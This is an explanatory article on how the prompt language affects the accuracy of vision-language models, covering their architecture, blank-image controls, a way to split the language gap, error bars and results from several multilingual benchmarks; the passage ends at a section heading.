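# Vision-language models whose accuracy depends on the language of the prompt

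## How a vision-language model reads a question, and how its use of the image is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a market stall and the question "How many melons are on the table?", it writes a number or picks one of the options given. Its accuracy often depends on the language of the question. The same model may answer a question about an image correctly in English and wrongly in another language. In the extreme case, it gets no more answers right with real images than with blank ones. The model may have a weak command of the language, or it may know the language but connect its words only loosely to what images contain. The test may also be at fault, for instance because of a bad translation. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and how much of the difference each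 accounts for is an open question.

### From image to answer

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language backbone. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits LLaVA, an open model from 2023, with making this design standard, and lists the InternVL and Qwen-VL families among the models that adopted it.

The vision encoder is a neural network that turns the image into vectors, lists of numbers that each describe a region of the picture. Developers usually use an encoder already trained to match images with captions. Such encoders keep the general meaning of a scene but discard some texture and fine spatial structure, according to *From Pixels to Words*. A model can therefore lose a detail before it processes the question, and this loss is the same whatever language the question is in.

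The connector converts these vectors into a form that the language backbone can process. The backbone is a language model that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of fixed length. In LLaVA, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes it, the connector was a single matrix W that multiplied the encoder's output Z to give H = WZ, a sequence of vectors, each the same length as the backbone's token vectors. The backbone then processes the image vectors and the prompt as one sequence and generates the answer token by token.

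Qwen3-VL, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the same design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer connector that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. Extra connectors add features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the backbone. The developers first trained only the main connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, then trained all the parts together. The captions came mostly from Chinese and English pages. Performance in other languages presumably depends largely on the backbone carrying over what the model learned from those two.

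Most VLMs compute their image features without access to the question, as *iGVLM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, and reuse the same features for every prompt. If one user asks about a photograph in English and another asks in Hindi, the connector passes identical vectors to the backbone both times. A difference in accuracy between the two languages must therefore come from the test itself or arise later in the model, while the backbone reads the prompt, relates it to the image or writes the answer.

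In many backbones, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in its experiments. If the image comes before the question, and any text before the image stays the same, the backbone processes the image identically whatever the language of the question. If the question comes first, its wording can affect that processing.

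In some models, translating the prompt could change the image vectors themselves. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, also fed the text of the instruction to the connector, so that it could extract the features most relevant to the task. When the connector did not receive the instruction, the model's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 70.4% to 63.4%. Liu and colleagues let the instruction adjust the encoder, which comes before the connector. Some recent models have no separate encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) borrows the input stage of one of them, Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified, which projects patches of raw pixels more or less directly into the backbone. Those projected patches still do not depend on the prompt, but nearly all of the visual processing then happens in the same network that handles the language.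 The designs of closed commercial models are largely unpublished, so it is an assumption that their image vectors stay the same when the prompt is translated.

### Accuracy, chance and the missing image

The prompt language is the language of the question, answer options and instructions, regardless of the language of any text in the image. A French road sign, for example, stays French when the question about it is in English. Researchers compare prompt languages using a parallel benchmark, a test that has the same questions about the same images in several languages. The language gap is a model's accuracy on those questions in English minus its accuracy in another prompt language.

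Accuracy should be compared with chance, the score expected from random guessing, which is about 25% on questions with four options. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, drew questions from ten benchmarks with two to five options each, so chance ranged from 50% down to 20%. They cut every question to two options before pooling the results. A model can score below chance when its expectations systematically lead it to the wrong option, or when the scoring program cannot find an answer in its response. Most tests count the latter, called an answer-extraction failure, as wrong.

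A model can score well above chance on a benchmark without using the images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) collected benchmark questions that need no picture, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and a question about the shape of a "round dirt circle". Other questions had probably leaked into the training data, so models could recall the answers. On MMMU, a set of college-level problems, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 53.6% with the images and 45.1% without them, a difference of 8.5 points. Random choice would give 22.1%. On SEED, another benchmark, the difference was 43.2 points. GPT-4V scored 71.6% with the images and 28.4% without them, and random choice would give 24.3%.

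In a no-image control, researchers remove the picture and send only the text. In a blank-image control, they replace each picture with a uniform white, grey or black one. The image gain is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy in the control, with both measured in the same prompt language. Its forerunner was multi-modal gain, a measure named in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* A negative image gain against the blank-image control is called a below-blank result, and it means the model got fewer questions right with the real pictures than with blank ones.

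A gain in accuracy from adding an image means little unless one knows which control it was measured against, because a model's score can vary widely between controls. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) ran several models on a task about possessive words with no image, with an empty image and with an unrelated one. GPT-4o scored 70.3%, 63.3% and 26.6% respectively. The smaller Ovis2-8B fell from 48.4% with no image to 0% with an empty one, while InternVL2.5-4B rose from 0% to 14.1%. A score of exactly 0% is hard to reach by guessing, which suggests that the change of input altered the kind of response the model gave, perhaps into something the scoring did not accept.

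Some researchers divide where others subtract, and report the share of accuracy that survives without the image. That share is misleading unless it allows for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance level c from both scores first:

blind retention = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

For one small model, the uncorrected shares on the benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.85. Correcting for chance reduced them to 0.27 and 0.66. Most of the model's apparent independence from the image on BLINK was guessing. A parallel benchmark has the same chance level in every language, so chance cancels when one subtracts, and the image gain needs no such correction.

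### A different meaning of "language bias"

Many papers on VLMs use "language bias" or "language priors" to mean a model's tendency to pick an answer from the wording alone, not an effect of which language the prompt is in. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of women playing soccer, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach". A model may fill in "volleyball" because that word usually goes with the others in the caption. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of a red banana. When asked whether the banana is yellow, models frequently answer yes. "Answer prior" is a better name for this tendency, and it is close to the term that Kang and colleagues use.

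Fang and colleagues measure how strongly the wording favours a wrong answer. They give the model only the text, then divide the probability of the model's own wrong guess by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct word. A value near 1 means that the wording strongly favours the wrong answer. In all five models they tested, higher values were associated with fewer correct completions once the image was present.

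Answer priors matter for the language gap because they may be stronger in some languages than in others. A good answer prior in English raises the English control score when a test contains guessable questions, but it produces errors when the picture contradicts expectation, as in Lee and colleagues' images of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword.

### Splitting the gap in two

The language gap and the image gain fit together exactly. In each language, accuracy with the real image equals the control score plus the image gain. Subtracting one language from the other gives

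language gap = (English control score − other language's control score) + (English image gain − other language's image gain)

The first bracket, the control part of the gap, is how much better the model does in English than in the other language when there is nothing to see. The second, the image part, is how much more a real picture raises the score in English than in the other language. The worked example below uses invented scores on a four-option test.

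| Prompt language (invented data) | Real image | Blank image | Image gain | Language gap | Control part | Image part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 35% | 25 | – | – | – |
| Language A | 45% | 34% | 11 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Language B | 30% | 33% | −3 | 30 | 2 | 28 |

With blank images, accuracy is almost the same in all three languages. Differences in how much the real image adds account for nearly all of English's lead, 14 of 15 points over language A and 28 of 30 over language B. Blind retention shows the same pattern, at 0.29 in English, 0.45 in A and 1.6 in B. A value above 1 means that the model did better without the real image, so B is a below-blank result.

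Splitting the gap into an image part and a control part shows where it appears, but explaining it takes further experiments. The image part can include errors that vision does not cause. A model that cannot interpret a question in language B cannot use it to find the relevant part of the image, so poor language ability also adds to the image part, as does a translation that names the wrong object. The control part can miss differences in language ability. The invented blank-image scores are all within ten points of chance, which leaves little room for them to differ, so a model could be much worse at language B than at English without the control part showing it.

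### Is minus three points a real effect?

Language B's −3 also comes from a limited number of questions. Suppose there were 400, and replacing the blank image with the real one changed whether the model answered correctly on 80 of them (20%). A net loss of 3 points would then mean that 46 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

Since both runs use the same questions, they should be compared question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Each question scores +1 if the real image turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 for the reverse and 0 if nothing changed. The average is −0.03, or −3 points. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, 0.20 − 0.0009, or about 0.199. Dividing this by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each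 side of the average, from about −7.4 to +1.4 points. It includes zero, so the real images may have made no difference, or may even have helped slightly.

Treating the runs as two separate samples would give a wider interval, from about −9.4 to +3.4. With the same rate of changed answers, a test would need roughly 850 questions for the interval around a 3-point loss to exclude zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that controlled comparisons can detect differences several times smaller if each question is asked repeatedly and the answers are averaged.

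Ten translations of 400 questions give 4,000 answers, but these are less informative than answers to 4,000 different questions, because a question that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the others. Miller treats the translations of each question as a cluster. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, allowing for the clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large. A study that covers many models and languages will also produce some below-blank results by chance. Among forty combinations of model and language where the true image gain is zero, about one would be expected to come out clearly negative.

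### What a blank image does

The blank-image control also assumes that a blank image has no effect on the model's output. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in a different context, the refusal of requests. They attached a plain white canvas to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, none of which mentioned an image. They ran these on 17 open models, some with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. They used the refusal rates on both sets to calculate each model's refusal threshold, the level of apparent risk at which it starts to refuse.

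The blank canvas clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. Qwen3-VL-2B went from refusing 40.0% of the harmless requests to refusing 74.1%, while one version of LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 61.8% of the harmful requests to 29.3%. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect. The average size of the threshold shift was 0.42 for the canvas and 0.43 for the photograph, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.97 across settings. Neutral text of the same length as the image did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where the comparison was possible, so at least in those settings, the presence of an image caused the shift, regardless of what the image showed.

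The effect of merely including an image is a reason to prefer a blank-image control to a no-image control when testing whether a model uses what a picture shows. The real and blank runs both include an image, so this effect should largely cancel. With a no-image control, the image gain combines this effect with the effect of the picture's content.

The blank-image score depends on how often the model declines to answer, as well as on what it can answer from the text alone. Models often answer confidently when the image is blank, but they may also decline, and a refusal counts as wrong. If a model declines more often in English than in language B, its English control score falls and its English image gain rises, so the image part of the gap grows for a reason unrelated to how well the model uses the image. Zhang and colleagues used only English requests and measured refusals, not accuracy,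 so their results don't show whether this happens. A study can check by counting refusals and unreadable answers separately, in every language and under every control.

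## How much accuracy changes when only the prompt language changes

The first multilingual tests with questions about images predate current VLMs. MaRVL, from 2021, tested reasoning about images in five languages, using pictures chosen to suit their speakers' cultures. xGQA, from 2022, extended an English set of questions about images to seven languages. M5 followed in 2024 with 41 languages and about 237,000 problems, according to *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026).

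Some multilingual tests can't measure a language gap because they aren't parallel benchmarks. Some collect separate questions for each language, and M5 shares only some of its questions across languages. Torres-Camps and colleagues give an example from the Kangaroo mathematics contest, which schoolchildren in more than 90 countries enter. An earlier dataset took its problems from the contest papers of four countries, but each country picks its own problems, so a model may score lower in one language because that country's paper was harder.

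### Six Indian languages, one set of images

*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) compared prompts in English with prompts in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, six languages that are the mother tongues of about three quarters of India's population. The 980 questions came from three English benchmarks: 400 from MathVista (mathematics problems with figures), 400 from ScienceQA and 180 from MMMU. The translation model IndicTrans2 translated the questions and answer options, and the images stayed unchanged. Eight models answered every question in all seven languages. The instruction to reply with an option's letter or a number was also in the prompt language.

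Every model did worse in every Indian language than in English. The table gives each model's accuracy in English, its best and worst Indian languages, and its language gap against the average of all six.

| Model | English | Best Indian language | Worst Indian language | Average of six | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.9% | 44.1% (Hindi) | 36.1% (Marathi) | 40.0% | 24.9 |
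| Llama-4-Maverick | 55.4% | 43.4% (Hindi) | 34.9% (Tamil) | 40.5% | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 44.6% (Hindi) | 40.5% (Tamil) | 43.2% | 11.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 51.8% | 42.6% (Telugu) | 41.3% (Kannada) | 42.0% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3% | 34.2% (Hindi) | 26.9% (Telugu) | 30.5% | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.3% | 39.1% (Bengali) | 32.6% (Kannada) | 34.8% | 15.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.6% | 29.8% (Hindi) | 22.3% (Tamil) | 25.2% | 20.4 |
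| Aya-Vision-8B | 42.0% | 33.6% (Hindi) | 11.6% (Telugu) | 20.2% | 21.9 |

These differences are too large to be chance. For each of the 48 combinations of model and Indian language, Swastik R compared the number of questions that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right, and the difference was significant at the 0.001 level in every case.

Qwen3-VL-30B answered about 636 of the 980 questions correctly in English and about 392 in the average Indian language. It led the next best model by 9.5 points in English, but that lead disappeared in the Indian languages, where it came fourth in average score and the top four models were within 3.2 points of each other.

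The gap in points also understates how much the weaker models lost. Aya-Vision-8B had a smaller gap than Qwen3-VL-30B, but it started from a much lower English score and lost just over half of its correct answers. Qwen3-VL-30B lost 38% of its correct answers and Gemma 3-27B lost 19%.

The gap between English and the Indian languages was somewhat smaller in a larger model. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 4.3 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the Indian languages and 1.0 point lower in English, so its gap was 15.5 points instead of 20.8. This is weak evidence about size in general because it compares only two sizes of one model.

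Hindi, Bengali and Marathi are Indo-Aryan languages, distantly related to English. Tamil, Telugu and Kannada belong to the unrelated Dravidian family. All eight models lost more accuracy in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones. The extra loss ranged from 0.1 points for Gemma 3-27B to 13.2 for Aya-Vision-8B. Much of Aya's extra loss came from answer-extraction failures, which made up 54.3% of its Dravidian responses and 21.9% of its Indo-Aryan ones. This is how it could score 11.6% in Telugu, worse than guessing. Its developers trained it on 23 languages, including only one of these six, Hindi, where it did best by far.

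Script does not explain all of the variation between languages. Hindi and Marathi use the same script, yet six of the eight models did worse in Marathi, and the average difference across all eight was 3.0 points.

The gap also depended on the kind of question. With prompts in the Indian languages instead of English, Gemma 3-27B lost 24.3 points on MathVista and 5.4 on MMMU but gained 2.7 on ScienceQA. Qwen3-VL-30B lost more than 21 points on each of the three.

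On MathVista, a scoring fault inflated some of the gaps. For the five models that Swastik R ran through online services (GPT-4o, Gemma, Llama, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL-32B), the scoring program gave credit for some correct answers in English but not for their translations. This could have added up to 9.2 points to a gap, so these models' figures are upper bounds, and Gemma's true gap might be very small. The fault did not affect the other three models, whose gaps were 20.4 to 21.9 points.

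A model may also give different answers in different languages without its total score changing. For each question, Swastik R found the answer that a model gave most often across the seven languages, then counted how many of its readable answers matched. The average share of matching answers ranged from 67.1% for Aya-Vision-8B to 80.8% for Llama-4-Maverick. Random guessing would give 55% to 61% on the multiple-choice questions.

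India's education policy calls for teaching in the home language until at least Grade 5 where possible. Swastik R presents the audit as a check to make before building tutoring systems on these models. Even in English, the models scored 42% to 65%, far below what tutoring would require.

Two features of the study's design, besides the prompt language, could have affected the accuracy gap. All the questions were originally in English, so any translation errors affected only the Indian-language versions. Text inside the images also stayed in English, and it appeared in 43.2% of the questions. Other studies reverse or remove these conditions.

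### A test written in Polish

*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language, which annotators wrote by hand in Polish to go with 1,117 images. To test the effect of prompt language, the researchers had a language model translate a sample of 465 questions into English and German, then corrected the translations by hand. They ran 11 models, five of them both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 16 settings.

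English had no general advantage. Accuracy was higher in English in eight settings and higher in Polish in the other eight. The table shows some of the results. A negative gap means the model was more accurate in the other language.

| Model | Polish | English | German | Gap, Polish | Gap, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 75.2% | 68.1% | 68.2% | −7.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning | 72.5% | 72.0% | 71.6% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
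| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.9% | 66.9% | 66.0% | −3.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 70.4% | 63.5% | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 61.7% | 56.3% | 58.0% | −5.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 8.3 | 2.2 |

Many of these gaps could be chance. If switching languages changed whether a model was right on a fifth of the 465 questions, a gap would have to exceed about 4 points for its 95% interval to exclude zero. Only three of the 16 differences between Polish and English are that large. Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning and GLM-4.6V did better in Polish, and Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning did better in English.

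Kołos and colleagues report that models which do well in Polish tend to lose accuracy when the questions are translated into English, while weaker ones often gain. They suggest that weaker models benefit from a language with more training data, while stronger ones make better use of the original wording. GPT-5.4 is an exception, as are two models built for Polish, which score low but still do better in Polish than in English.

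The content of the test probably favours Polish prompts too. About a quarter of the sampled questions are about the Polish language, including grammar, spelling, idioms and dialects. Translating such a question can easily lose what it depends on. For open-ended questions, the models also had to answer in Polish, even when the prompt was in another language.

The comparison between English and German is fairer because both versions are translations. Accuracy was higher in English in 13 of the 16 settings, and the average difference across all 16 was about 2 points in favor of English. The gap between these two well-resourced languages seems to be real but small for most models, though it was 6.9 points for GPT-5.4.

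### Charts with translated labels

The images in the Indian audit also contained English text. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MInfoVisQA*, translated the text in the images as well as the questions. They started with 128 questions about 87 charts and 41 tables, rebuilt each chart or table from code or cell contents, and redrew it in 24 languages with the same numbers. In their opening example, GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, was asked a question in English. It correctly answered "Winter" when the chart was in English, but answered "Autumn" when the chart was in Japanese.

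They tested 25 models in two settings. In one, the chart, question and answer share a language. In the other, the question and answer stay in English or Chinese while the chart appears in each of the other 23 languages. Neither setting alone isolates the effect of the prompt language, since the first changes the chart, question and answer together and the second changes only the chart.

Even when the questions stayed in English, all 25 models were less accurate on average when the chart was in another language. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, 4.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and 17.8 for Chart-R1, a model specialised in charts.

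Comparing the two settings gives an estimate of the effect of prompt language. For any chart that is not in English, the benchmark has one score for an English question and another for a question in the chart's language, both with the same image. The last two columns below compare these scores, averaged over the 23 languages other than English. The averages in the last column are calculated from Jiang and colleagues' scores for each language.

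| Model | English chart, English question | Other charts, English question | Other charts, question in the chart's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 86.7% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 82.8% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.6% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.2% | 54.2% | 64.0% |
| Chart-R1 | 58.6% | 40.8% | 48.9% |

The three strongest models had almost the same average accuracy whether the question was in English or in the chart's language. Qwen3.5-397B scored 9.8 points lower with English questions, and Chart-R1 scored 8.1 points lower. Asking in English can reduce accuracy when the labels are in Arabic or Korean.

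This is partly because the answer had to be in the language of the question. An English question about an Arabic chart may require the model to translate a label, while an Arabic question lets it copy the label. Jiang and colleagues separately examined answers that need no translation, such as numbers. With English questions, GPT-6-Astra still lost 2.95 points on these when the chart was not in English, and MiniMax-M3, an open model, lost 11.15. A language mismatch between question and chart may therefore lower accuracy even when the answer needs no translation, although a translated chart can also be harder to read regardless of the question's language.

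In 29.7% of the Indian audit's questions, an important word from the English question or its options also appeared in the image. A model prompted in English could match that word directly to the label, but one prompted in Tamil had to connect a Tamil word to an English one. This mismatch may explain some of the gap, which might shrink if the labels were in Tamil too. Swastik R points out that the English labels could also narrow the gap, because a model that struggles with the Tamil question can fall back on the English in the image.

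English and Chinese questions can also be compared on nearly the same images, since 22 of the 23 chart languages are in both averages. English questions gave the higher average for 19 of the 25 models, Chinese questions for five, and one model tied. The differences ranged from 4.8 points in favour of English to 2.1 in favour of Chinese. As with German, the advantage of English over another well-resourced language was usually small.

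Averages over many languages can hide large losses in a few. Gemini-3.8-Flash and Kimi-K3 both averaged about 80.4% when the chart and question were in the same language. Across the 24 languages, Gemini's scores varied by 7.8 points and Kimi's by 20.3, mostly because Kimi scored only 64.1% in Telugu. Translation quality may contribute to such differences. The two people who checked the benchmark were native Chinese speakers who also knew English and relied on translation tools for the other 22 languages.

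### Languages with little text online

Torres-Camps and colleagues tested whether the gap varies with the amount of text available in a language. Their benchmark, M3Kang, contains 1,747 multiple-choice problems from the Kangaroo contest, automatically translated into up to 108 languages. Each problem comes both as text and as an image of the whole problem, including the translated words. Changing the language therefore changes the image as well as the prompt, as in the MInfoVisQA setting where everything is in one language.

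The evaluation covered 16 of the languages, grouped by their share of the text on the web. Languages in the low-resource group, such as Swahili and Maltese, each have less than 0.1%. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 76.4% in English and 75.4% in the low-resource group, a gap of 1.0 point. The gap was 7.9 points for Claude-4-Sonnet (67.1% and 59.2%), 18.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (40.0% and 22.0%) and 25.7 for Kimi-Thinking-2506 (50.5% and 24.8%).

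Each problem has five options, so random guessing would score 20%, and the Qwen and Kimi models score only a little above that in low-resource languages. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is weak in every language. Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, had a gap of 7.5 points, slightly less than Claude's, but it scored only 28.8% in English.

Some translations weren't good enough to use, so the set of problems differed slightly between languages. To check whether the remaining problems in each language were unusually easy or hard, Torres-Camps and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on the English versions of those problems with their accuracy on the full English set. Twelve of the 16 languages passed this check. Across those 12, accuracy rose with a language's share of the web for every model except Gemini-2.5-Pro.

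The contest's organisers also supplied results from more than 68,000 students in Catalonia. On one of the harder papers, Kimi-Thinking-2506 would have placed above about 95% of these students when working in English and above 18% in low-resource languages.

Adding an English translation of the question to the prompt, produced by a separate and fairly small translation model, removed most of the difference in accuracy between languages. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap between high- and low-resource languages fell from 12.3 points to 3.1. This is what one would expect if the model could solve many of the problems but could not understand the questions, though the translation may also help in other ways.

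Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025), in *M4-RAG*, found a similar difference between high- and low-resource languages with a smaller change to the prompt. Using questions about food and culture in 42 languages, they compared English and translated versions of the instruction template, which includes the system message and the directions for formatting the answer. Across 11 open models, accuracy mostly fell by 1% to 2% in high-resource languages and by more in low-resource ones.

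Translating background information had a much larger effect. Anugraha and colleagues gave the models a helpful passage with each question, first in English and then in the target language. In low-resource languages on CVQA, one of the two question sets, Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 32.4% when the passage was translated. Pangea, a model trained specifically on multilingual and multicultural data, lost 28.8%. Another model had written the CVQA passages with access to the correct answers, so the passages usually contained the information needed. Much of the loss must therefore come from how the models read and use text rather than how they process the image.

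These results may differ from those of the Indian audit partly because less of the text was translated. Translating only the instructions leaves most of what a model needs to understand unchanged. Swastik R also translated the question and the options, and in a mathematics problem every quantity and relation in that text can matter.

### Where the gap is small

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English, German and Spanish on six tasks designed for children aged 5 to 12. The tasks cover mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, visual patterns, mental rotation and reasoning about what other people believe. Professional translators had prepared the German and Spanish questions for use with children, so translation errors should be rarer than in machine-translated tests.

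The researchers conclude that the models are robust across the three languages. Models that did well on a task in English generally did well on it in German and Spanish too. This correlation is weaker evidence than a direct measure of the gap, because it could hold even if every model scored somewhat lower in one language. On mental rotation, the models were close to chance in English, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The researchers also ran some models only once in German and Spanish, compared with at least ten times in English.

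There were exceptions even here, with many models scoring lower on vocabulary in German or Spanish and some doing worse in mathematics. The vocabulary task gives a single word and asks which of four pictures it matches, so there is no long question to misunderstand. A model that fails either does not know the word or does not connect it with the right picture.

For recent models, MInfoVisQA covers the widest range of languages. The three OpenAI models below are listed from oldest to newest, and each chart is in the same language as its question.

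| Model | English | German | Swahili | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.7% | 75.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.2% | 80.5% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 86.7% | 84.4% | 85.2% | 79.7% | 77.3% |

The gap for Telugu fell from 18.0 points in GPT-5.5 to 10.9 in GPT-5.6-Sol and 9.4 in GPT-6-Astra. Each of the 128 questions is worth 0.8 points, so GPT-6-Astra's gap for Swahili is only two questions and could easily be chance. Its gap for Telugu is 12 questions. If a fifth of the answers changed between the languages, the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 17 points, so the Telugu gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

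Newer models can still have large gaps. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that is newer but much smaller than Qwen3.5-397B, scored 64.1% in English and 28.1% in Telugu.

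## When a real image helps no more than a blank one

A model that is less accurate in Hindi than in English might use the image equally well in both languages but draw on less knowledge when prompted in Hindi, or it might use the image well only in English. The accuracy gap alone doesn't show how much the image contributed, but asking the same questions without the real image helps distinguish the two cases.

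No published result found so far shows a model doing worse with a real image than with a blank one when the prompt isn't in English. One may well exist, perhaps in an appendix or a medical journal. The nearest evidence comes from three tests that removed the image, two in English and several Indian languages and one in Punjabi. In all three, the real image raised every model's average score in every language. The size of the gain varied, partly because models respond differently when they have no picture.

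### A score near zero is a different problem

Very low scores with real images are easier to find, and they can make it seem that the image lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Multilingual Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives results for CogVLM, an early open model, on a multilingual version of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Guessing gives about 50%. CogVLM scored 85.7% in English, 20.0% in Russian and 1.9% in Chinese.

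Guessing cannot explain an accuracy of 1.9%. POPE has as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, so a model that ignored the picture and always answered "yes" would get half the questions right. CogVLM's recall in Chinese, the share of "yes" questions that it answered correctly, was 100%. If that figure covered every "yes" question, accuracy would be at least 50%. It probably covers only the few replies that the scoring program could parse, with the rest counted as wrong.

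A blank image would then have scored close to zero too. Without a blank-image control, we can't know, so the result doesn't show that the real image did worse than a blank one. A correction method from the same paper raised the model's accuracy to 64.9% in Russian and 41.2% in Chinese.

### The Indian audit without its images

In *Do Multilingual VLMs Reason Equally?*, the first version of the Indian audit, Swastik R (2026) gave one of the eight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all 980 questions without their images. The table splits each language gap into a control part (English's lead without images) and an image part (how much more images add to accuracy in English than in the other language). The last column, calculated from the accuracies and failure rates in the revised paper, excludes answers that the scoring program could not read.

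| Prompt language | With image | Without image | Image gain | Control part | Image part | Image gain, readable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.3% | 35.8% | 15.5 | – | – | 7.3 |
| Hindi | 34.2% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Bengali | 32.7% | 24.5% | 8.2 | 11.3 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Marathi | 30.0% | 25.1% | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 6.7 |
| Tamil | 28.7% | 19.0% | 9.7 | 16.8 | 5.8 | 11.2 |
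| Telugu | 26.9% | 20.7% | 6.2 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| Kannada | 30.6% | 23.7% | 6.9 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

The image helped in all seven languages. Even the smallest gain, 4.9 points in Marathi, is probably not due to chance. If adding the image changed whether the model was right on a fifth of the questions, the 95% interval for that gain would run from about 2 to 8 points.

With the image, the model scored 17.1 points higher in English than in Hindi. With only the text, it scored 9.8 points higher (35.8% against 26.0%), so more than half of the gap was present without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 15.5 points in English and 8.2 in Hindi, which accounts for the other 7.3 points. The text-only gap was also the larger part in the other five languages, though only slightly in Marathi.

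In the first version of the paper, Swastik R took the smaller gains in the Indian languages as a sign that models use an image less when they understand the text poorly. The revised version is more cautious and attributes part of the difference to the form of the model's replies.

Without the image, 26.2% of the English replies contained a refusal phrase, and the share that the scoring program could not read rose from 6.6% to 24.8%. Declining to answer a question about a missing picture is reasonable, but the scoring counted it as wrong. The English score therefore fell partly because the model declined to answer more often. In Marathi, the unreadable share hardly changed (20.8% with the image and 19.5% without).

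When only readable answers count, the image gain in English falls from 15.5 points to 7.3, which is within the range for the Indian languages, 3.8 (Hindi) to 11.2. (The image part of Hindi's gap is also 7.3 points, by coincidence.) Hindi has the smallest gain on this measure because, as in English, the model often failed to answer without the image. The share of unreadable answers in Hindi rose from 10.6% with the image to 24.5% without it.

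The share of the gap that depends on the image therefore changes with how unreadable answers are scored. The next table shows averages across the six Indian languages. Its middle row gives each unreadable answer 0.284 points, the chance rate that Swastik R uses elsewhere in the revised paper.

| Unreadable answers | Language gap | Control part | Image part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 20.8 | 12.7 | 8.1 |
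| Credited at the chance rate | 17.0 | 12.6 | 4.4 |
| Left out | 16.9 | 16.8 | 0.1 |

The control part is at least 12.6 points under all three methods, while the image part could be anywhere from close to zero to 8.1 points. Leaving out unreadable answers probably makes the image part too small, because the model is likely to decline most often on questions that depend heavily on the picture. Dropping those from the no-image run leaves questions that are easier to answer from the text.

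Without any images, the model scored 47.6% among readable answers in English, well above the chance rate of 28.4%. In the Indian languages it scored between 26.1% and 34.4%. It could work out or recall many answers from the English text alone, but few from the translations. Faulty translations or a weak command of the languages could produce this pattern.

Scoring faults also reduced the measured gains. For this model, up to 198 of the 980 questions could not be marked correct in any language, because the answer key didn't match any answer the program accepted. Excluding those questions raises the English gain from 15.5 to about 19 points and the Marathi gain from 4.9 to about 6, but leaves the comparison between languages roughly the same. A more serious limit is that the test covers only one fairly small model and one form of prompt.

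### Free answers scored from 0 to 10

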